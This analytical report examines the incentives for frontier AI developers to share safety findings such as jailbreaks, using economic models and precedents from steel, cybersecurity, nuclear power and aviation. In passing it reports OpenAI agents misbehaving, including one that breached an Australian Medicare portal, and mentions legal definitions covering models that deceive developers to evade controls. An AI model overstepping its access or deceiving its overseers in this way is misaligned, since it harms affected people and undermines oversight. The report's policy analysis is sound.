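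In more general versions of the model, sharing can raise or lower security. In one example, a firm that receives its partner's information cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because the saving outweighs the extra risk, but the people whose data it holds might not be.

The second model gives the opposite result for spending. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) also models two firms, but these sell competing products to customers who care about security. Each firm chooses how much to invest in security and how much to share, then sets its price. Sharing risks leaks that would frighten customers away, but customers also have more confidence in a firm when they know a competitor is helping it prevent breaches. In this model, when one firm shares more, the other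 shares and invests more, at least as long as investment by one doesn't take too many customers from the other.

Gal-Or and Ghose attribute the difference mainly to demand. In the earlier model, security only prevents losses, so help from a partner replaces a firm's own effort. In their model, security also attracts customers and lets both firms charge more, so extra security is still profitable after the partner has helped. If sharing instead reduced demand, neither firm would share.

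The better model for AI developers depends on what customers can see. A business choosing a chatbot can find out that Google belongs to the FMF, but not how many jailbreaks Google sent to Amazon last quarter. Customers' added confidence therefore comes largely from membership, and a member that shares nothing benefits from it almost as much as one that shares a lot. This weakens the case for applying the more optimistic model to the forum. Customers might still notice the results of sharing, such as fewer public failures, but they would struggle to tell which member's findings were responsible.

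Gal-Or and Ghose also predict that firms share more when their products are closer substitutes, because better security lets them compete less on price. The steel industry, where researchers have measured exchange between rivals most directly, gives some evidence against this.

### Steel mills that traded without an agreement

In the 1980s, American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces, regularly exchanged technical secrets even though they competed with each other. For *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), von Hippel interviewed managers at 11 of these firms, mostly by telephone. He chose the four largest, six others at random, and Quanex, because other firms had named it as an exception to this sharing. All except Quanex traded know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Some trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

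The firms had no sharing agreement. An engineer with a problem called someone he had met at a conference, and that person decided whether to help. Nobody kept a record of who had helped whom, but managers insisted that the exchange was mutual, and they knew which firms had something to offer in return.

von Hippel explained this with a model much like the repeated exchange above. A piece of know-how is worth R to a firm even if its rival has it too, and a further ΔR if the rival doesn't. Receiving know-how is then worth R, and giving it away costs ΔR, so these are the v and r of the earlier example. Trading pays in the long run if R is larger than ΔR. He thought this was usually true, because most know-how was useful without being vital, and a competent rival could work it out anyway.

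Sometimes ΔR was large. Only one mill could roll a particular shape of steel, and it earned an extra $140 a ton from it, at a time when a ton of ordinary wire rod cost about $284 to make. The mill kept the method secret for several years, until its production staff infuriated the sales department by explaining it to a competitor at an industry meeting.

The closest parallel to an AI race comes from aerospace engineers, who told von Hippel's team that they normally exchanged most know-how freely but stopped when their companies were about to compete for an important government contract. They resumed once the contract was awarded. Rivals had no time during the competition to work out solutions themselves, so even ordinary know-how became worth withholding. This evidence is anecdotal, but it matches the prediction that firms lose more by sharing during a race. Frontier developers may always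 be a few months away from their next such competition.

*Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms* (Schrader, 1990) reports a larger survey that supports much of this account. Schrader sent questionnaires to 477 technical managers at minimills and specialty steel companies and got 294 usable replies. In the previous year, 85% of respondents had received a request for technical information from someone at another firm, and 83% had provided some at least once.

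To find out when managers refuse, Schrader asked half of them about the last request they had granted and half about the last one they had refused, and received 119 accounts of sharing and 85 of refusal. Managers were more likely to help when the person asking was technically knowledgeable and seemed likely to return the favour, or could have found the answer elsewhere. They were less likely to help a direct competitor, or to give away something important to their own firm. Even so, about 29% of the cases where they helped probably involved a competitor.

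The effect of direct competition is evidence against Gal-Or and Ghose's prediction, but only indirectly, because most steel know-how isn't about security. The replies are also self-reports, and a manager might not want to remember giving a competitor something valuable.

In interviews, steel managers described a norm that limited leaks. A firm that received information wasn't supposed to pass it on, but could tell a third firm who the original owner was. The owner then decided whether to share it again. AI developers could adopt a similar rule for jailbreaks. If developer A told B about a flaw, B could tell C only that A knew of a flaw worth asking about.

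A steel mill engineer who asked for help knew at once whether he had been refused and could soon test whether the advice worked, so q in the repeated exchange was close to 1. An agreement can't easily reproduce this. Members of the FMF are often supposed to volunteer findings that nobody else knows to ask for, which makes q much lower. They might raise q by asking each other specific questions, such as whether anyone has seen a particular attack. A rival could still lie, but lying is riskier than staying silent if the truth comes out later.

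### Threat-sharing groups where a few members supply most of the data

Cybersecurity has many formal sharing groups, and some publish figures. The US government has run one, Automated Indicator Sharing, since 2016. Participants can send and receive indicators, which are technical signs of attacks, such as the internet addresses that attackers use. Participation is free, voluntary, and open to companies as well as government agencies.

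The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG) has audited the programme repeatedly. The table uses figures from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). (CISA is the agency that runs the programme.)

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
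| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

In these figures, the number of participants is a poor guide to how much was shared. Half of the participants left between 2020 and 2021, but the volume fell by less than a fifth. The next year, only 15 more left, and the volume fell by more than 90%, mostly because one government participant that had been sharing about 9 million indicators stopped. The recovery in 2024 was also mostly due to one participant, a newly joined cybersecurity platform that provided 89% of what was shared with all participants and 83% of what was shared with government agencies.

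The 2015 Act, on which the sponsors modelled the AI bill, gave the participants legal protection throughout. So removing legal risk doesn't by itself persuade most members to contribute. But many of these participants were probably ordinary organisations that joined to receive warnings and had few to share. Six frontier developers are more alike, and each sees attacks on its own models that nobody else sees, so their contributions might be more even.

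The volume of information shared is a poor measure of its usefulness. DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) found that participation and volume had grown since 2016, but the quality of the information had improved little, partly because few participants were sharing. DHS OIG (2022) reached a similar conclusion about quality for 2019 and 2020. Participants interviewed for the 2025 audit found the programme useful, but only 10 of the 135 whom the auditors asked for their views responded, and those 10 may have been more satisfied than the rest.

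Another way to judge usefulness is to check how much of the shared information is new. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) studied a volunteer group of more than 4,000 members that formed during the COVID-19 pandemic to identify malicious websites. The group's blocklist mostly repeated what commercial sources already had, and existing detection systems had already detected 58.4% of the sites when they were added. Members' own suggestions often failed an automated quality check, which kept false alarms low but excluded much of what only the members knew.

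The group did better on COVID-19, the subject it was founded for. Existing systems already covered only 25.1% of the COVID-19 sites on its list, although these made up less than 4% of the list. This gives some support to the FMF's decision to keep its agreement narrow, since a small collection of jailbreaks that members can't find elsewhere may be more useful than a large one full of public examples.

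Delay matters too. Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, submitted program files containing traceable network addresses and watched how information about them spread between security companies. Once companies shared the information, someone almost always acted to disrupt the threat. But some companies passed on only part of what they extracted, and a few bottlenecks delayed information for hours or days. The study is good evidence that selective sharing reduces a network's value even when its members all take part in some sense.

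Leaks can end a sharing relationship. Gal-Or and Ghose describe how, in 2003, the security company NGSS cut its ties with CERT, a reporting centre sponsored by the US government. NGSS claimed that CERT had passed its vulnerability reports to third parties, including potential competitors. Around the same time, a hacker intercepted documents from CERT and published details of a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software. Members who fear leaks may react less visibly, by staying in the group but sharing less.

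### How much do AI developers disclose?

The Frontier Model Forum says in general terms that its members have shared findings, which suggests that at least some are passing between them, but it publishes no figures. Its public statements don't show whether one member sent nine tenths of the findings, as in the government programme, or all six contributed equally.

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum warned that if joining a sharing group exposes companies to compulsory reporting, they "will rationally limit what they share". It also warned that members may send so much low-value material that recipients can't find what matters. The number of findings shared would therefore not prove whether sharing was good or poor.

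Public disclosures give only indirect evidence about private ones. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. This shows that the company will admit to embarrassing incidents, though often months later, but not whether other developers heard about them sooner. Nineteen is far fewer than the tens of thousands of incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were reportedly investigating, but that total isn't OpenAI's alone, and nobody may have learned anything new from many of those incidents.

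The Medicare case is more worrying. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026 and that the government did not hear of it until September. The government had the most obvious need to know, since the agent had entered its system. A company that is slow to tell a victim might be slower still to tell a competitor, who has less claim to the information. But a developer may warn rivals about a technical failure because it can do so without admitting legal responsibility to anyone. We also can't tell from the delay when OpenAI itself understood what had happened, which matters a lot for deciding whether it withheld anything.

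Counting published safety papers also wouldn't settle whether developers share too little. A developer that published fewer might be keeping its methods secret, sending them privately to other developers, or doing less safety research. A rise could also mislead, since a developer might publish many minor results while withholding the two or three that its rivals most need.

People who worry about unpublished safety research sometimes see private channels between developers as a partial solution. A developer's lawyers and press office might let researchers send five rivals a sensitive result that they would never approve for publication. Developers could then share more with each other while publishing less. University researchers and smaller companies would still lose access, and outsiders could no longer check the work for mistakes. The argument also assumes that developers use the private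 channel, which nobody outside can confirm.

To show that developers share too little, we would need examples of findings that one developer withheld, that another didn't already have, and whose benefit to others would have outweighed the burden of sharing them. The best evidence is probably the observation by Gekker and colleagues that organisations often hear nothing of a failure until it happens to them. This directly describes a lack of sharing, but it doesn't show how often this happens between FMF members or how much of the harm a warning would have prevented.

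The British tests in summer 2026 are a more specific example, since AISI, not the other developer, told OpenAI about that developer's agents. If the developer already knew about the problem and had told OpenAI earlier, OpenAI might have checked its own agents sooner. But the developer may also have learned of it from AISI, in which case it could not have warned OpenAI earlier.

The forum could answer much of this without revealing any findings, by publishing how many are shared and how long they take to reach recipients, which its accounts now leave out. The cybersecurity studies suggest that it should also report how many findings were new to the recipients. The largest sender's share of the total would by itself show whether the six developers are exchanging findings or one is supplying the other five.

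## Could a central body or payments create the sharing that pairs would not?

Developers keep some findings to themselves because they would lose more than they would gain by sharing them. The developers that would benefit from a finding could pay the one that made it to share it. Or all the developers could share through a hub, a central body that replaces the separate links between pairs.

### Paying the developer in the middle

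In the earlier star of six developers, the centre loses 0.1 on each of its five links and cuts them all, although each outer developer gains 0.9 from its link. A transfer, which is a payment in money or in kind that makes a link worth having, would prevent this. If each outer developer pays the centre 0.1, the centre breaks even and no longer gains by cutting a link. The outer developers keep 0.8 each, so the star is now stable as well as efficient for the developers. Any payment from 0.1 to 0.9 would work, so the developers could bargain over the amount.

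These payments can sustain a star once it exists, but they can't start one. The first two developers to link would lose 0.1 each, since neither has other partners whose findings it could pass on, and a payment between them can't remove their joint loss of 0.2. The second link would give its two parties a joint gain of 0.05, and the fifth would give 0.80. So the outer developers need a way to commit together, for example by each promising to pay the centre 0.1 if all five links form.

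Bloch and Jackson (2007), in *The formation of networks with transfers among players*, studied which payments can support which networks. They varied whether players can pay only their own partners or can also subsidise other people's links, whether a promised payment can depend on the whole network or only on one link, and whether players can pay others not to form a link. They showed that each option addresses either a particular kind of externality or the way a link's value depends on which other links exist.

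The conditional promise in the star is an example of a payment that depends on the whole network. Subsidies from third parties matter when a link mainly helps people outside it. In the earlier version of A's jailbreak, where nearly all the harm would fall on the public, A and B would each lose 1 from a link, while C would gain 1 and the public would gain 5. A and B can't make the link worthwhile by paying each other, and even if C gave them its whole gain, they would still be 1 short. A government could secure the public's gain of 5 by paying A and B 1 each.

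Paying others not to link can help when links hurt outsiders. In the leakage example, a developer paid its partner 0.07 to turn down a third partner. Real developers would be unwise to try this, because a competition lawyer would see it as paying another company to refuse to deal with a rival.

Developers already pay outside researchers for jailbreaks, but they don't pay rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic have each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that defeats a model's safeguards on biological weapons across a set of questions. That amount might cover the staff time spent finding a jailbreak, but it would fall far short of compensating a developer for the secrecy it loses by warning a rival about an unreleased model. Warnings are also hard to sell because, as the economist Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962, a buyer can't tell what information is worth until it has the information,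 and then it no longer needs to pay.

The participant at the centre of a star can also earn too much. In *Structural holes in social networks*, Goyal and Vega-Redondo studied people who trade through intermediaries and found that they form a star, with a single intermediary who earns much more than everyone else. Suppose each pair among six participants creates a value of 1 and splits it equally with any intermediary between them. In a star, before link costs, the centre gets 5.83 and each of the others gets 1.83. A company that made itself the only route between developers could charge high prices, which is a reason to prefer a non-profit that the developers control.

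### Is the Frontier Model Forum such a centre?

The FMF has some of the right features for a central body. It sells no models, so a member that sends it a finding doesn't strengthen a competitor at the centre. Its members fund it through fees, which work like the transfers in the star.

The Frontier Model Forum differs from the centre of the star in that it makes few findings of its own. The papers on its publications list are mostly guidance, such as *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* and *Adversarial Distillation*. In the connections model this is a serious weakness. With δ = 0.5 and c = 0.6, put a hub with no findings between six developers. Each developer gets 0.25 from each of the other five, minus 0.6 for its link to the hub, which leaves 0.65. The hub also needs 0.6 to maintain each of its six links. If the developers cover this equally, each keeps only 0.05, compared with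 an average of 0.67 in the star with a developer at its centre.

However, the model assumes that information loses half its value at each step, and a well-run hub could avoid this by passing reports on promptly and in full. Each developer would then get 0.5 from each of the others and keep 1.30 after paying for the hub. So a hub with no findings of its own is valuable only if very little is lost when it passes reports on. A common format for jailbreak reports, like the rating system the forum proposed in November, can help reduce that loss.

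A hub also reduces the number of contracts. Six developers that deal separately need 15 agreements, and a seventh developer would add six more. If each developer signs only with the hub, six agreements are enough, and a seventh developer adds one. Lawyers can review one set of rules on permitted uses, and engineers can learn one secure system. A hub could also remove the sender's name, although this offers little protection with six members. A recipient could guess the sender correctly at least one time in five, and everyone would know that a warning about OpenAI's next model came from OpenAI.

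Each member of a hub still decides whether to send a finding, but the hub may change the incentives, because a member caught withholding could lose the findings of five developers instead of one. The table extends the last section's repeated exchange, in which withholding is noticed a quarter of the time, to a group of six that excludes any member caught withholding.

| Arrangement | Received each quarter | Lost by sharing own finding | Lowest w at which sharing lasts |
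|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 1 | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| Six developers, secrecy mostly lost at the first disclosure | 5 | 1.5 | 0.63 |
| Six developers, each recipient adds the same loss | 5 | 3.0 | 0.86 |

The group does better than the pair only if a developer loses less than five times as much by telling five rivals as by telling one. This is plausible when the information is about a jailbreak. But if a warning prompts each recipient to speed up its own project, the developer's loss may well grow with every recipient.

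The calculation also assumes that the group will exclude a member that sends nothing. Sharing is voluntary under the FMF's agreement, so that member has broken no rule. The forum has the paperwork and secure channels of a hub but, as far as outsiders can tell, no threat of exclusion, which the second row of the table requires.

### Testers who see several developers' models

Government testers could be better messengers in one respect, because they produce their own findings. In 2025, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A tester that finds such a flaw in one company's agent could check other companies' agents for it without asking any developer to volunteer information.

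CAISI may not be stable enough to serve as the central body. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, leaving it without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Developers give CAISI access voluntarily, so one that doubted whether the next director would keep its secrets could offer less. But Britain's AISI has shown that a tester can tell one developer something about another's models, by giving OpenAI the count of incidents involving an unnamed competitor.

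Independent evaluators have recently gained deeper access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would get access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that bank regulators place inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations (Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), each within an agreed scope. The four organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

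METR therefore has people inside, or working closely with, two competitors. It can compare how they handle the same problem and publish general lessons that both will read. But neither company has said that METR may privately tell one what it learned in confidence from the other, and the contracts probably don't allow it. METR also has a strong reason to be careful, because it could lose access to both companies after a single leak.

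An evaluator could help without relaying any findings. Suppose METR checked whether Anthropic had sent the forum every finding that met an agreed definition, and published only a yes or a no. Withholding would then be more likely to be detected. In the earlier example, raising the chance of detection from 5% to 50% would lower the weight a developer must put on the next quarter from 0.97 to 0.75. Nobody appears to have given METR this task, and a developer could still disagree about which findings qualified. But the check would expose much less of the developers' confidential information than a direct exchange of their internal logs.

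### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another central body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the companies began discussing it before Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for coordination in September. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He proposed a self-regulatory body like FINRA, which oversees American brokers.

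The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported in September that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had not publicly announced a launch by early December.

The plans focus more on standards than on sharing. The fullest public account is Li's (李) *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. It lists support for outside testing of models before release, rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, ways to make developers keep their voluntary commitments, and certification of auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority would test models itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI, which some members thought lacked the resources for it.

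None of this creates a channel between developers, but the rules on incidents could, depending on who receives the reports. The authority would fill the gap that the FMF's agreement leaves for incidents if developers had to report to it and it circulated the lessons. If each developer only had to publish a report or send it to a government, the authority's role would be limited to writing the reporting forms.

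The authority will also have trouble making anyone comply. FINRA's power comes from American law, which generally requires brokers that deal with the public to join, and a government agency supervises it. The three developers first wanted federal oversight too. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* still said that the industry and the administration might agree on such a regulator. Stan reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against such a body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

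The authority might still be useful for certifying auditors. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a four-point White House commitment at the end of September, centred on independent audits and internal controls. Unlike the forum's agreement, the commitment covers SpaceXAI. If several signatories hired the same auditor, that auditor would be in much the same position as METR.

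| Body | Developers it reaches | Own findings? | What it can pass between developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMF | Its six members | Few | Whatever members choose to send |
| CAISI | At least five that let it test models | Yes | Unknown |
| AISI | Several, including OpenAI | Yes | A count of incidents, in one known case |
| METR | Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes | What it publishes, after redactions |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Undecided | Perhaps | No known plan to share findings |

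### Reactors and airlines

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, defended the talks among the three developers by citing airlines as a precedent for competitors helping each other on safety, according to Claims Journal. Airlines and nuclear power companies built hubs that lasted, after a disaster in each industry had shown the harm that can result when a warning isn't passed on.

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling. They realised their mistake in time. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, who had not been told about Davis-Besse, made the same mistake with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and part of the core melted. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all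 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots but not TWA's.

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the Three Mile Island accident. It collects reports of equipment failures and human errors, works out which ones matter to other plants, and sends the lessons to every plant. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other utilities inspects and grades each plant. The team also checks whether the plant has acted on earlier warnings.

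A utility that hid problems from INPO ran several risks. INPO's inspectors might find the problems. The chief executives heard one another's grades at an annual meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considered the grades when setting premiums. The federal regulator had its own inspectors living near each plant and could shut the plant down. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) describes the best-known confrontation. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned the company's management in a letter that reached its board, and the company's top two executives soon left.

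The owners also had a direct financial interest in one another's safety. Under American law, if the damage from a nuclear accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, the owner of every other large reactor must contribute, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. The law therefore made the externality h, the effect of a link on outsiders, strongly positive.

American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year to fewer than one. INPO can't take all the credit, because the regulator tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and the industry's ownership changed. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram linked deregulation and consolidation to a 10% rise in reactors' operating performance. INPO also failed conspicuously at Davis-Besse,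 where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the regulator had caught it.

The aviation programme ASIAS (Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing) relies less on inspection. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry started it in 2007, and airlines that fly nearly all American commercial flights now contribute flight-recorder data and voluntary reports from pilots and other staff. MITRE, a non-profit, holds and analyses the data. An airline can compare itself with the industry average but can't look up a competitor's data, and the rules bar the FAA from using the data to punish anyone.

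Withholding information from ASIAS is difficult partly because the recorders run on every flight, so an airline doesn't decide each time whether to mention a steep descent. Pilots choose whether to file a report, but the FAA generally doesn't punish a pilot who promptly reports an honest mistake. A pilot who stays silent can lose that protection if the mistake is discovered another way.

ASIAS's achievements are harder to measure. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, an industry and government group, reports that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but ASIAS existed for only the last year or so of that period. Having the data doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it, either. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan airport in Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators searched existing records of flights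 there. They found 15,214 occasions in a little over three years when an airliner and a helicopter had come within about a nautical mile of each other, with less than 400 feet of vertical separation.

AI developers face few of these pressures. Evaluators work inside Anthropic by invitation, which Anthropic could presumably withdraw. No common insurer raises a developer's premium for poor grades, and no law makes Google pay for a disaster that OpenAI causes. Developers do fear that one company's accident would bring regulation on all of them, but that threat is vaguer than a $150 million bill.

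Competition also differs across these industries. Most nuclear utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly, so they could help a plant in another state without losing customers. Airlines compete hard for passengers but buy their aircraft from the same few manufacturers, so an airline that reports a dangerous approach reveals nothing about how to build an aeroplane. An AI developer is more like an airline that designs its own aircraft. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill saw a similar obstacle to an INPO for offshore drilling, because oil companies worry about revealing proprietary technology to competitors.

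The flight recorders are perhaps the easiest part to copy, since developers already log what their agents do. A hub could receive an automatic feed of narrow items, such as scrambled copies of prompts that defeated a safeguard, and tell each developer which ones had also appeared elsewhere. Developers would have to agree to the feed only once, before any of them knew whose failures it would reveal. The feed would do little for warnings about new capabilities, because those come from a few people's judgement about a test result, which no recorder would pick up.

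### Would compulsory reports do the job?

Some governments now require developers to report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a developer 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

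These laws replace only a small part of private sharing. California's definition covers events such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Most jailbreaks and near misses fall outside it. The reports also go to the state, and other developers may learn of them only from an anonymized annual summary.

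A legal duty to disclose could in principle stop developers from withholding safety information. If a developer loses r by disclosing and the authorities discover concealment with probability q, the fine must be at least r/q to make disclosure worthwhile. With a 5% chance of discovery, that is twenty times the loss from disclosing. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so at the same chance of discovery a developer would expect to pay at most $50,000 per violation. A large developer could ignore the fine, although it would probably worry more about the scandal.

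The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if joining a sharing group exposes them to compulsory reporting. It also argues that overly broad reporting rules will discourage companies from volunteering early warnings. The forum has an interest in saying this, since its members would have to file the reports, but there is some evidence from older industries.

Aviation supports part of the warning. In two cases, people were reluctant to report to someone who could use the report against them. In 1975 the FAA invited pilots to report their own near misses, but many didn't trust the agency because it could take away their licences. The FAA handed the programme to NASA the following year. NASA had no power to punish anyone and removed names from the reports, and it has since collected about two million reports. In 2008 a similar programme at American Airlines lapsed when the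 company and its pilots' union couldn't agree on protection from discipline.

The nuclear industry is evidence against the broader warning that compulsory reports drive out voluntary ones. Utilities have had to report significant events to the regulator throughout INPO's existence, and INPO drew on those reports for its own warnings. The utilities resisted publicity. INPO gave some of its reports to the regulator on condition that they stayed confidential. A campaign group sued to see them, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could keep them secret, partly so that companies would keep volunteering such information.

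So the FMF is probably right that sharing safety information with a group shouldn't trigger a duty to report, but lawmakers can write a reporting duty that avoids this. California's duty arises from the incident, whether or not the developer tells the FMF. Sharing could still hurt a developer by creating a record of what it knew and when. A legislature could address that by barring regulators from using what a developer told a sharing group, while leaving them free to find the same facts elsewhere.

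### Do hubs shut out rivals?

The companies that run a hub may use it to keep others out, and critics could cite the FMF's entry rules as an example. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* limits entry to companies with frontier models, and its *Our mission* defines such a model, roughly, as one that outperforms everything that has been in wide use for at least a year. A competent start-up that is 18 months behind doesn't qualify, even if many people use its model and attackers can easily misuse it.

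The rule has an innocent explanation, since a company that far behind would have few warnings about new capabilities to share. The Frontier Model Forum has also admitted Meta, which competes directly with several of its founders. But there is no sign yet of the wider sharing the forum promised in February.

The planned authority raises the same worry more strongly, because it would write rules that others might have to follow. Li reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, but that the authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the authority would become a barrier to entry, and that open-source developers in particular would be unable to help set the standards. A company would have a fair complaint if it had no vote on a standard and then needed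 a certificate to sell to banks.

American law gives excluded rivals some protection. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news cooperative whose by-laws let members make it hard for their local competitors to join. The ruling allowed newspapers to pool their news but not to use the pool against competitors in this way. A developer turned away by the forum could try the same argument, but it would have to show that the forum's findings mattered to its ability to compete. Nobody outside the forum knows what those findings are.

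The forum could answer much of the objection by sharing some information with developers that aren't members. INPO and ASIAS both try to reach every operator, because the next accident could happen anywhere. Members could send patched jailbreaks and threat reports to any developer that accepts the rules on use, and keep warnings about unreleased models within the forum. Smaller developers would send little in return at first. But a developer loses little by sharing a jailbreak it has already patched, and a jailbreak can hurt people whichever developer's model it works on.
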